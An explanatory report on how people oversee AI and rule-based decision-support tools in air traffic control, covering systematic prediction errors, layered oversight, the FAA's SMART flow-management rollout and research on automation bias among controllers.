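# How people supervise AI decision-support tools in safety-critical work, and who finds the systematic errors

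## The tools, the people and what counts as a systematic error

A decision-support tool is software that predicts, warns or recommends while a person makes the decision. Air traffic controllers use such tools to predict where aircraft will be in a few minutes, and radiologists use them to find suspect regions on a scan. Power-grid operators want tools that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines. In each field, employers and regulators count on people to notice when the tool is wrong.

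It is reasonable to ask an operator to catch a single bad output. It is harder to catch an error that returns every time certain conditions hold, because each instance may reach a different person on a different day and look sensible to them. Supervisors, technicians, safety staff, developers and regulators see less of each case than the operator does, but more of the pattern. The central question about this kind of supervision is which of these people are in a position to notice a repeating error, and whether they do.

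Air traffic control has two jobs, separation and flow management, and software supports both. Separation means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Controllers do this minute by minute, with each team working one block of airspace, called a sector. Flow management means planning routes and departure times so that demand does not exceed what the sectors and airports can handle.

### What the tools do

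Most of the tools are based on trajectory prediction. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives controllers of cruising traffic the En Route Decision Support Tool. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the software uses each aircraft's flight plan, performance characteristics and track, along with forecast winds, to predict its trajectory. It then checks the trajectories against one another and against restricted airspace, and displays an alert where it predicts a conflict. Controllers call this check a conflict probe. They can also run it on a change before ordering it. For example, if a pilot requests a more direct route, the controller can enter it as a trial plan and see whether an alert appears. If none does, the FAA expects the controller to make every effort to grant the request, unless the change would probably disrupt another sector.

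Short-term conflict alert works much closer to the event. It uses surveillance data to warn of aircraft that are about to come too near each other, up to two minutes ahead according to SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, distinguishes controller tools, which supply information for planning and do not dictate a course of action, from safety nets such as this alert, which exist only to alert a pilot or controller to imminent danger.

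Some software also recommends a way out of the conflict. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) ranked the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Decision support is in the lower part of the scale, where the computer offers a complete set of options (level 2), a short list (level 3) or one suggestion (level 4). The council wanted automation to stay low on the scale wherever the consequences of an action are uncertain. Handing an aircraft to the next controller has predictable results, but an instruction to an aircraft is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may carry it out incorrectly.

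These established tools are essentially rule-based. Programmers wrote the calculation, and engineers set the values at which an alert appears. A machine-learning program instead derives its predictions from past examples. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) name four uses of AI in air traffic control: forecasting traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicting trajectories, predicting collisions and recommending conflict-free trajectories. They do not say which control centres run such systems. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe one further use as a proposal. Supervisors decide when to split a busy sector or merge two quiet ones using information scattered over several platforms, with no integrated tool. The proposed system would predict when a change is needed and then either recommend a new layout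 or put it in place automatically.

Whether a tool uses a written formula or a trained model matters less for catching a repeated error than for fixing it. A wrong wind forecast causes errors in a formula as easily as in a trained model. But an engineer can change a threshold in a formula directly, and may have to retrain the model.

### Who sees what, and what they can change

For US en route centres, the FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* and *Section 6. En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST)* define much of what controllers and supervisors may do. Gaube and colleagues outline the roles further removed from frontline work.

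| Role | What they see | Over what period | What they may switch off or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Alerts and predictions for one sector, beside radar and pilots' reports | Continuously, while on position | Override a recommendation; suppress a particular alert |
| Planning controller | Predicted conflicts, requests and handovers for the sector | The traffic about to arrive | Test and coordinate changes of route or altitude |
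| Shift supervisor | Workload and state of the tools across several sectors | One shift | Split or merge sectors; disable a malfunctioning tool |
| Flow manager | Demand against capacity over many sectors and airports | Mostly hours ahead | Routes and departure times |
| Technical staff | Faults, outages and the state of data links | As faults arise, and at planned maintenance | Take equipment out of service and restore it |
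| Safety department | Incident reports, audits and trends | Scheduled reviews, and after incidents | Demand evidence; order corrections; suspend a system |
| Developer | Logged inputs, calculations, and accepted or rejected recommendations | Many flights, after the event | Code, parameters and trained models |
| Regulator | Certification records, audit findings, serious incidents | Periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Rules and certification requirements |

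Controllers can suppress alerts and stop conflict checks, but mostly only in individual cases. The FAA lets them suppress a conflict alert between specific aircraft, which counts as a statement that they have acted or will act on it. They may suppress alerts among a whole group only if it consists of military aircraft on special operations that are exempt from the standard separation rules. They may not suppress an alert at a colleague's position without coordinating first. In the planning tool, they can stop the conflict probe for one aircraft, but must normally restart it before passing that aircraft on.

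The people who see conflict alerts every day cannot change the settings that trigger them. The FAA's *Section 2. Procedures* allows a facility's air traffic manager to turn off the display of these alerts in specified sectors. The values that determine when an alert appears come from an approved manual, and a centre needs the agreement of a support office above it to use different ones.

Supervisors also depend on what others tell them. When an equipment fault may be distorting alerts, the FAA has the national operations manager tell the centre's operations manager, who tells the supervisors, who must make sure that every sector team knows. This chain begins with somebody who already knows of a malfunction, so a tool that calculates wrongly on working equipment does not trigger it.

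### An error that looks plausible every time

The error of a prediction is the predicted value minus the actual value. It has two parts, e = b(c) + ε, where b(c) is a bias that depends on the conditions c, and ε is scatter that averages to zero over many cases. The scatter is random error, which arises, for example, when one pilot slows down early or another starts a climb late. An error is systematic when b(c) is not zero under some set of conditions, so that it recurs whenever those conditions hold.

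*Wind Information Requirements for NextGen Applications, Phase 3 Final Report* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2014) covers procedures in which aircraft must reach a point at a set time or keep an assigned spacing. These procedures can perform significantly worse when the wind information differs from the winds the aircraft actually fly through.

In an invented example with round numbers, the wind over a region blows from the west at 20 knots, but the forecast used by the trajectory predictor puts it at 50. An eastbound airliner about to enter the region flies at 450 knots through the air. The predictor calculates its ground speed as 500 knots, but its actual ground speed will be 470, so after 20 minutes it will be 10 nautical miles short of its predicted position. A northbound aircraft, with the wind from the side, will be within a mile of its predicted position.

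Now suppose that the two routes cross at the same altitude and that the tool raises an alert when it predicts a distance below 5 miles. If both aircraft will actually reach the crossing together after 20 minutes, the tool predicts that they will pass about 7 miles apart and raises no alert. If the eastbound aircraft starts 10 miles further back, the tool predicts a near-collision, although the aircraft would actually pass about 7 miles apart.

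Nothing on the screen looks odd in either case. A westerly wind of 50 knots and a ground speed of 500 knots are both ordinary at cruising height. The radar data don't contradict the forecast either, because the aircraft has not yet reached the air in question. The airliner later turns out to be a little late, which is common.

Someone can see the bias only by comparing cases. Suppose the usual scatter in a 20-minute prediction has a standard deviation of 8 miles. A single error of 10 miles is then unremarkable. Over 25 eastbound flights, the uncertainty of the average falls to 8/√25, or 1.6 miles, and a bias of 10 miles stands out. But if the same person averages equal numbers of eastbound and westbound flights, the bias disappears from the average, because westbound aircraft will be 10 miles ahead of their predictions. Someone therefore has to sort the cases by the condition that matters,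 and may not know beforehand which condition that is.

Missing wind data are easier for controllers to handle than incorrect wind data. When current forecast data are unavailable, the FAA tells controllers to keep using the tool but remember that alerts and trajectories may be affected. They can do that because they know the data are missing, whereas a forecast that arrives on time but is wrong by 30 knots gives them no such cue.

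### Misses, false alerts and where errors come from

The wind error produced a miss in one case and a false alert in the other. A false alert appears on the screen and the controller has to evaluate it, whereas a miss leaves nothing to evaluate. A miss can even support a bad decision, since the FAA's reason for granting a pilot's request is a trial plan without alerts.

Making the software more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alerts. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes the task for conflict alert as minimizing false alerts while making sure that real conflicts trigger a timely warning. This is hardest near airports, where separation minima are smaller and aircraft turn, climb and descend more often.

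Better inputs can ease the trade-off. When an aircraft is climbing towards another but will level off below it, software that has only the track may project the climb too far and raise an alert. It will do the same for the next pair in that position, because the data it uses don't include the altitude the crew has selected. The SESAR Joint Undertaking tested a version of conflict alert that receives such settings from the aircraft by data link. Nuisance alerts fell, while the rate of relevant alerts held steady or rose. Eleven countries have put that version into service, including Germany, Poland and the UK.

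In other cases the data are right but the settings do not suit the place. EUROCONTROL (2009), the European air navigation organisation, analysed conflict alert at the military control centre at Semmerzake in Belgium. Formation flights, which stay close together on purpose, and a large number of tracks from radar echoes alone were setting off many nuisance alerts. The remedy was to tune the parameters to that environment and model some specific solutions. Software that performs acceptably at a civil centre may therefore produce many false alerts at a military one, without any fault in the program. An error in the model itself, such as a climb rate too steep for one type of aircraft, would affect that type at every centre.

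Local working rules can cause errors too. Controllers often hold a climbing aircraft at an interim altitude for a while, and the accuracy of conflict probe alerts, including those in surrounding sectors, depends on entering that altitude in the computer. Some facilities waive this requirement. The FAA then requires them to tell controllers and supervisors, including those in adjacent areas and facilities, that the alerts may be misleading. A controller may therefore face a recurring error caused by a waiver in a neighbouring area or facility.

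### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues provide a framework for this chain of people. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy, human factors and law. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

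That definition is demanding because oversight must be "deliberate". An organisation has to assign the duty to named roles, train people for it and include it in the organisation's structure. If a controller happens to mention over coffee that the arrival times have been off all week, the remark is useful but doesn't count as oversight under this definition.

The framework's bottom layer is the task layer, which consists of the job itself, the AI system, the people who do the job with it, and the rules and structures around them. At least three layers of oversight surround it. People in real-time oversight check single outputs as they appear, and halt, change or override them before harm results. People in systemic oversight look across many cases to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the tool, or to change how people work with it. People in compliance oversight enforce regulations and contracts.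 The layers describe roles, so one person can hold several. For example, a radiologist who corrects one patient's report is doing real-time oversight, and also informs systemic oversight by telling the developers that such mistakes keep occurring.

Overseers in every layer repeat the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and people detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. In the wind example, real-time oversight fails at monitoring. The controller can override any recommendation, but the information that would justify doing so is spread over dozens of flights in several sectors. A developer with the logs could find the bias, provided the logs contain the wind values and somebody thinks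 of sorting the flights by direction.

In the paper's air traffic control appendix, controllers and their supervisors carry out real-time oversight. They watch alerts and predictions, compare them with other instruments, and may disable a malfunctioning system or pass the problem to technical teams. Three groups look for systemic errors. Experienced controllers, such as supervisors, continually test the AI's performance and compare notes across sectors to find patterns in its errors. Safety engineers look for the root causes of what controllers report and translate them into technical specifications. Developers and data scientists analyse accepted and rejected recommendations alongside the record of the computation, and retrain the models. That record would include the wind estimates used for each trajectory, which are the data needed in the invented case. Reviews take place at intervals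 such as weekly or monthly, and after safety incidents.

All this is a worked template and does not measure how well the arrangement performs. The paper's own sub-teams, each with knowledge of its field, filled in the same form for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, to see whether the form was usable and what they could learn from it. The air traffic control example includes no count of errors found, time to detection or comparison between centres. Older advice of this kind also sets out what should happen and does not measure results. In 1998 the National Research Council wanted operators to monitor the first experience with new tools very carefully and to have mechanisms for responding rapidly to it.

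The template also gives one person many duties. During the shift, the supervisor balances traffic across sectors, watches workload and decides whether to switch a system off. The appendix names the same supervisor as an example of the experienced controller who tests the AI and collects colleagues' reports of its recurring errors. It does not specify how much time the supervisor has for this, or whether anyone in the control room can see the logs the developers use.

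## Local and national assessment of the same tool

A shift supervisor can compare how a tool behaves across the sectors of one control centre. But the United States has 22 en route centres, and a supervisor in Atlanta has little reason to know how the tool behaved in Seattle last week. This gap matters in flow management because a new route or departure time in one centre usually alters the traffic in others. A recommended change has to be judged both for the unit that will carry it out and for the network, usually by different people in different buildings with different information.

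### Who manages the flow

In the United States, the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, manages the network. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* describes the center's task as balancing national demand with the capacity of the system, which handles up to 50,000 flights a day. The travel site The Points Guy visited the center and found that nobody there talks to pilots. The staff plan around storms, space launches, military activity and controller shortages. The Points Guy also reports that they hold a conference call with the major air traffic facilities and the airlines every two hours from 7:15 a.m. to 9:15 p.m.

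The facilities have their own traffic managers. When one of these managers calls the Command Center, the call usually goes to a national specialist for either airports or severe weather, according to an article in the magazine WATCH. For a problem at an airport, the specialist works out a course of action with the affected facilities, which then set up the schedule for arriving aircraft and ask for extra spacing between them.

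Europe divides the work in a similar way, but across national borders. Local flow managers at each control centre declare how many aircraft their sectors can take, and request a restriction when they expect more. EUROCONTROL, as Network Manager, sees the demand on all the centres together and assigns departure slots to the flights concerned, some of which may start several countries away. In both systems, a restriction often begins with a request from people who know the sector, and the central unit works out how it would affect everyone else.

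### What each side knows

A local traffic manager knows many things that are hard to put into a database. She might know that a sector's official capacity assumes an experienced team, and that one of tonight's controllers qualified last month. She might also know that training flights from a nearby airfield fill the lower levels on clear Saturdays, that pilots ask to leave a certain route when the wind blows across the mountains, or that the line of storms in the forecast has already broken up.

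The Command Center's staff learn such things only if somebody reports them or a data feed includes them. But they can see that the neighbouring centre is already full, or that three facilities want to send their traffic through the same gap in the weather. They can also compare sites.

The FAA made such a comparison after a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025. It examined airports across the country where helicopters cross the paths of arriving and departing aircraft. Administrator Bryan Bedford told the Senate in 2026 that the agency had found a structural reliance on visual separation (keeping aircraft apart by sight) in places where that was not enough (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). In March 2026 the FAA suspended the practice between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports.

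A single control tower could not have found out how common the practice was. But the example concerns a working method rather than a software error, and the nationwide review came only after the accident. Bedford told the senators that the data had existed and that the failure was in not acting on them. A national office can compare sites, but it needs a reason to make a particular comparison.

### Good for the sector, bad for the network

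An invented example shows how local and national assessments of the same tool can differ. Thunderstorms reduce the capacity of sector A, which can no longer take 12 of the flights due in the next hour. Holding the 12 on the ground for 10 minutes each would cause 120 minutes of delay. A tool instead recommends a detour through sector B that adds 2 minutes per flight, a total of 24 minutes. For the manager responsible for sector A, this solves the problem and saves 96 minutes.

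But Sector B was nearly full, so its manager has to delay 30 other departures by 5 minutes each to make room, which adds 150 minutes. The detour therefore adds 174 minutes across the network, 54 more than holding the flights would have.

Nothing goes wrong in A, so its manager has no reason to reject the recommendation, then or later. The manager of B sees a busy hour and may not know that a tool caused it, so it looks like bad luck. If the tool consistently overestimates the room in B, this is a systematic error that will recur whenever storms reach A.

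The opposite case is easier to catch. Suppose the detour is best for the network on the figures available in Warrenton, but B is short of experienced staff that evening. B's manager can see the shortage and refuse the detour. Afterwards, however, the national staff see a sector with spare capacity turning traffic away. Unless the manager records a reason, the national staff can't tell whether the refusal was sound or overcautious, and the tool will make the same recommendation next time.

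### What SMART does

Since September 2026 the FAA has been using an AI tool, SMART, that depends on this division of knowledge. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a cloud-based "planning layer" that works alongside the existing systems. The software analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, the state of the airspace and operational constraints. It predicts where traffic will build up, recommends routes and departure times, and updates both as conditions change. It draws on about 200 data streams, including one on controller staffing, so it receives some local knowledge, but a count of the controllers on duty would not show that one of them is new.

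The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announced the contract with the developer, Air Space Intelligence, on 22 June. The contract covers Flow Management Data and Services, a platform that is to replace the decades-old system the Command Center uses to manage traffic flow, and SMART, an enhancement within that platform. The company already supplied a similar tool, Flyways AI, to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). An Alaska executive told Michigan Public, in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), that it took a while to convince the dispatchers that the tool was only an aid. Experience at an airline is a limited guide here, because a dispatcher is responsible for one carrier's flights and does not have to consider how a detour affects sector B.

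SMART is for flow management, not separation. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, told KUNR that it was designed for traffic managers, who run the airspace as a whole, and that controllers would still keep aircraft apart. The "potential conflicts" that the FAA says SMART identifies seem to be mainly clashes between schedules and capacity, not the kind of conflict that a conflict probe looks for. CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reported that in June an FAA adviser described a "bounded introduction" at 24,000 feet and above, which is higher than any mountain in the country and well away from the crowded airspace around airports.

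These limits make a single bad recommendation less dangerous. A poor route plan leaves time for correction, and a controller still separates the aircraft that fly it. But a flow tool that repeatedly sends too much traffic to one sector raises the workload of the controllers who keep aircraft separated there.

The type of software affects which errors to expect. Davis writes in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning, not the generative AI behind chatbots. Members of Congress have nevertheless worried that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Inventing facts is a typical chatbot failure, but a forecasting model is more likely to fail by producing an ordinary-looking figure that is wrong under certain conditions, as the wind forecast did in the earlier example.

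### Several reviews of one recommendation

In a statement of 10 November, reported in AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the FAA said that its specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and forward scheduling recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center sends them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to implement them. If Davis is describing the same group, the specialists work in a dedicated SMART operations centre staffed around the clock. Recommended reroutes then go to the airlines, which may also decline them, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

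| Reviewer | What they are placed to judge | What they may be unable to see |
|---|---|---|
| SMART specialists, Washington | Whether the data and the forecast make sense | Conditions in a particular sector |
| Command Center, Warrenton | Effects on other centres and airports | Experience of tonight's team; local habits |
| Local management | Whether the facility can handle the traffic | Delays that the change causes elsewhere |
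| Airline | Fuel, time and connections for its own flights | Workload of controllers; other airlines' delays |

The reviewers' duties in the table are inferred from their positions, because the FAA's public descriptions don't specify what each must check. The accounts also differ on who decides locally. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution writes that local controllers can choose to accept a suggestion. MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* quotes the FAA's wording at the launch, which gives the choice to "local leadership". If managers decide, they can accept a reroute without having to handle the aircraft themselves, and the controller who does handle it may not know that SMART suggested the reroute unless somebody labels the flight.

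Several reviews are safer than one only if the reviewers do their own checking. Suppose three reviewers, working carefully, would each stop 60 per cent of bad recommendations, independently of one another. About 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would get past all three. If each reviewer relaxed because the other two were there, and stopped only 20 per cent, then 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would get through, more than the 40 per cent that one careful reviewer would miss. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a measurement of how the staff who review SMART's output behave. But the arrangement encourages this kind of reliance, because officials in Washington can treat the facility's right to refuse as the final safeguard, while the facility can reasonably suppose that two national offices have already examined whatever reaches it.

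The reviewers may also share a source of error. SMART is promoted partly for its shared data on schedules, weather and capacity, which addresses a real problem because airlines and the FAA have often planned with different data. However, if the shared weather data is wrong, the recommendation will seem reasonable to every office that relies on it. The only independent check is then a local manager with another source, such as reports from pilots who have just flown the route.

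In one case Bedford described, a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture reflected, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. He told a House subcommittee on 1 December that SMART's predictive data could have helped planners route flights around the storm, according to MeriTalk. This is a claim about what the tool could have done, not a result from its use. The case also shows what happens when many people rely on the same out-of-date weather picture.

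### From Washington to the whole country

SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports, and the FAA planned a 90-day validation period. At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised gradual progress, saying "We slow roll this," according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. In August he had expected to complete the deployment in spring 2027, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026). The FAA extended the tool to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch.

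The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told WWNO in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and could not speak to the system's effect on the workforce. On the day the system started, Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. In a statement published in Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, he said he had learned that nobody had consulted controllers on the design or trained them before the launch. A conversation with Bedford later eased some of his worries.

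On 9 October more than two dozen members of the House asked the FAA to pause the tool until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked what standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, several sources had told the members that frontline safety workers heard of the rollout only days ahead or not at all. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and the platform around it. Their letter set no deadline. MeriTalk reported that their questions included whether the FAA had measurable standards for safety and reliability and a process for continuously monitoring performance.

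The 10 November statement did not address the questions about testing and training. According to Davis, officials said elsewhere that phased operational testing, employee training and assessments had preceded the expansion. They have not published the assessment results.

On 13 November, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for nearly five hours. In another letter, on 24 November, 24 House Democrats mentioned the failure and asked what would keep air traffic control running if SMART had an outage. AVweb reported that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Nothing in the public record contradicts that, and the failure's timing, three days after the expansion, is not evidence of a connection.

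In the November letter, the Democrats also cited reports that the agency may have punished staff for warning that such a fast rollout was unsafe. News accounts of the letter give no names or details, so the allegation remains second-hand. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. If this happened, it would also give other staff a reason to keep suspicions about the tool to themselves.

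Bedford answered some of the criticism before the House subcommittee on 1 December, 71 days after the launch. He testified that the FAA was validating SMART with airlines to help them find better routes for the flight plans they submit, MeriTalk reported. He said the agency had expanded the tool because aviation stakeholders asked to test it on routes outside the capital region. He also said that SMART ran separately from the systems in towers and en route centres, that controllers kept their authority over separation, and that the agency had embedded a safety officer in the project. When Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show whether the tool was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any.

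His reason for expanding has some merit. A trial around Washington can't expose an error that depends on conditions in Denver or Miami, and airlines fly most of their routes elsewhere. But this supports adding sites, not necessarily adding them all at once. While some centres worked without SMART, the FAA could compare their delays and sector loads with those of the centres that had it. After 10 November the rollout included every en route centre, so none was left for comparison.

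SMART is separate from controllers' systems, so it can't corrupt the radar display or a conflict alert if it crashes or produces nonsense. That is a substantial safeguard, but SMART's recommendations still affect air traffic through the people who act on them. When a manager accepts a reroute and an airline files it, a controller receives an aircraft that would otherwise have been somewhere else. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, called the FAA's assurances insufficient. He argued that if SMART really left controllers' procedures unchanged, the main aviation labour groups would be confirming it, and "we are hearing the opposite".

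### Who collects the refusals

A facility's refusal is valuable evidence because it can show where local knowledge contradicts the tool. A single refusal may reflect temporary difficulties in one sector, but repeated refusals from different centres under similar conditions would suggest a problem with the tool itself. Somebody has to collect all the refusals, with the reasons for them, and look for this pattern.

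The FAA doesn't assign this task to anybody in its fact sheet or in the reported contents of its announcements. The SMART operations centre would be a natural place for it, since every recommendation passes through the FAA's specialists. The embedded safety officer is another candidate, though Bedford's reported testimony doesn't make clear what data the officer receives or whether the officer can stop the tool. Air Space Intelligence, the developer, might also analyse the refusals. The FAA may well have an internal process for this already. House Democrats asked in their November letter how the agency measures the reliability and use of SMART's routing recommendations.

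Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86 per cent. This is the only public acceptance rate, and it comes from an airline that supports the programme. It could equally mean that the tool is usually right or that managers approve most of what two national offices send them. The managers' reasons for the eight refusals would be more informative, but they are not public. If the managers had all refused the same detour in the same weather, that would justify an investigation, but unrelated staffing problems in eight sectors would be little evidence against SMART.

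A recommended reroute can go unused because the facility rejects it or because the airline does, perhaps for lack of fuel or because passengers would miss connections. If the log recorded only "not used", nobody could later tell which refusals concerned the airspace.

By 10 November, according to the FAA, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help. The agency put the average saving for each flight at 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel. Infobae noted that the agency did not explain how it calculated these savings or what it compared them with. *Airways* magazine, cited by Infobae, pointed out that the FAA had also not given the facilities' acceptance rate.

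An average per rerouted flight would also leave out the kind of harm in the invented example. An agency could truthfully report that the 12 rerouted flights saved 8 minutes each, but the 150 minutes of delay fell on 30 other flights that never received a recommendation. To detect that, the FAA would have to measure delay across all the affected sectors and compare it with similar days without the reroute.

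The number of cases is also small. There were 180 reroutes in 50 days, or between three and four a day, and they seem to have come in clusters. Delta says 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November. If Delta and the FAA count in the same way, those flights made up about a sixth of the national total. Flights that avoid the same storm share the same forecast, so 29 good outcomes that day are closer to one success than to 29 independent ones. An error that appears only in another kind of weather might not have had a chance to occur.

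SMART also changes the order in which local and national knowledge enter a decision. When a facility asks the Command Center for relief, its staff have to explain the problem, so the Command Center learns what they know about local conditions. A SMART recommendation starts in Washington and reaches the facility last. The local manager can accept or reject it, and facilities can say more on the conference call held every two hours. Whether the reason for a rejection reaches the people who maintain the model depends on a procedure that the FAA has not publicly described.

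## How well operators catch a single wrong recommendation

The Atlanta facilities refused 8 of SMART's 58 recommendations, but the resulting 86 per cent acceptance rate does not show how well their managers checked them. If 4 of the 58 were wrong, for example, the 8 refusals could have included all 4 or none of them. To measure how well people check, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. This is easiest in an experiment, where they plant the errors themselves.

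### The check as a detection task

Psychologists analyse this kind of check with signal detection theory, in which the signal here is a wrong recommendation. The operator's hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones she overrides. In the first version of the Atlanta example, the hit rate is 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 7 per cent (4 out of 54). In the second version, the hit rate is 0 and the false-alarm rate is 15 per cent.

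How often an operator catches wrong advice and how often she rejects good advice both depend on how clearly the available evidence distinguishes the two. They also depend on her decision threshold, which is how much contrary evidence she wants before she overrides the tool. An operator with a low threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good advice.

The best threshold depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the evidence against a recommendation can be scored on a scale. Sound recommendations score 0 on average and wrong ones score *d*, and both kinds scatter around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator overrides whenever the score is above *k*. If a share *p* of the recommendations is wrong, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

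k = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a needless override / cost of following wrong advice)]

The table shows this formula's results for a hypothetical operator with *d* = 2, which means she can tell wrong advice from sound advice fairly well.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Cost of following wrong advice, compared with a needless override | Wrong advice caught | Sound advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
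| 1 in 2 | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 3 | Equal | 74% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 times as high | 74% | 9% |

The traffic manager's skill is the same in every row. When errors become rare, she catches only a tenth of them even if she is careful, because a recommendation that looks somewhat odd is still much more likely to be right than wrong. She can keep catching three quarters of the errors if they are serious enough to justify rejecting more recommendations. But out of 1,000 recommendations, she would then reject about 89 sound ones to stop 7 of the 10 wrong ones, and she would soon have to explain that record to the Command Center.

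The formula also assumes that she examines every recommendation equally closely. But she has little reason to look for contrary evidence when the tool is almost always right, and little time to do so on a busy shift. When Rein, Masalonis and colleagues wrote *Separation Management* (2012), a technical note for the FAA, the conflict probe's warnings appeared only on the planning controller's display. The researchers expected a controller working a sector alone, particularly under high workload, to look at that display very little or not at all.

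### The two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or lack of output, over other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) calls commission and omission. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the tool did not prompt them.

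An air traffic controller makes an error of commission if she turns an aircraft as the tool recommends even though the radar shows another aircraft in the way. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks two converging aircraft because no alert has appeared. Omission errors are harder to guard against because, when the tool misses a conflict, she has no recommendation to check.

A mistake counts as automation bias only if "other available evidence" contradicted the tool. In the earlier example of the wrong wind forecast, the controller who approved a route had no such evidence in front of her, so her mistake was not due to automation bias, and greater vigilance would not have helped much.

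*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a clear medical example of an error of commission. Lyell and colleagues studied people prescribing drugs with a decision-support system. When the system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient, prescribing errors rose by 56.9 per cent.

Agudo and colleagues also cite figures from a system in daily use, which are harder to interpret. Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. Yet only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be too compliant, but these two figures are not enough to show it. The 18 per cent covers only high ratings, while the 3.2 per cent covers all ratings, and the officials might be right to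 accept most of the low ones. A high rating might also be reasonable for someone whose chance of reoffending is well below half. To judge whether officials comply too much, one would need to know how often they accepted ratings that later proved wrong.

### Controllers working with an unreliable aid

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) had experienced, fully qualified controllers look for conflicts between aircraft in a simulation, with and without an aid. The traffic followed a future concept called Free Flight, in which pilots share decisions with controllers. A reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected a particular conflict better manually than with the aid.

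This comparison with manual work is stronger evidence than a count of missed conflicts, because controllers miss some conflicts even without a tool. Here the tool made detection worse, even though the participants were professionals doing something close to their own job.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared an aid that tended to miss conflicts with one that tended to raise false alarms. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse with the aid that missed conflicts, although this difference was only marginally significant.

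Rein and colleagues give figures from a 2010 publication by the same two researchers, again with certified controllers. One aid flagged 67 per cent of conflicts and raised no false alarms, and controllers using it did about as well as with no aid. The other aid flagged every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers using it did significantly better than unaided, by about half a standard deviation, which is conventionally a moderate effect. The second aid was also right more often overall (75 per cent against 67), so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

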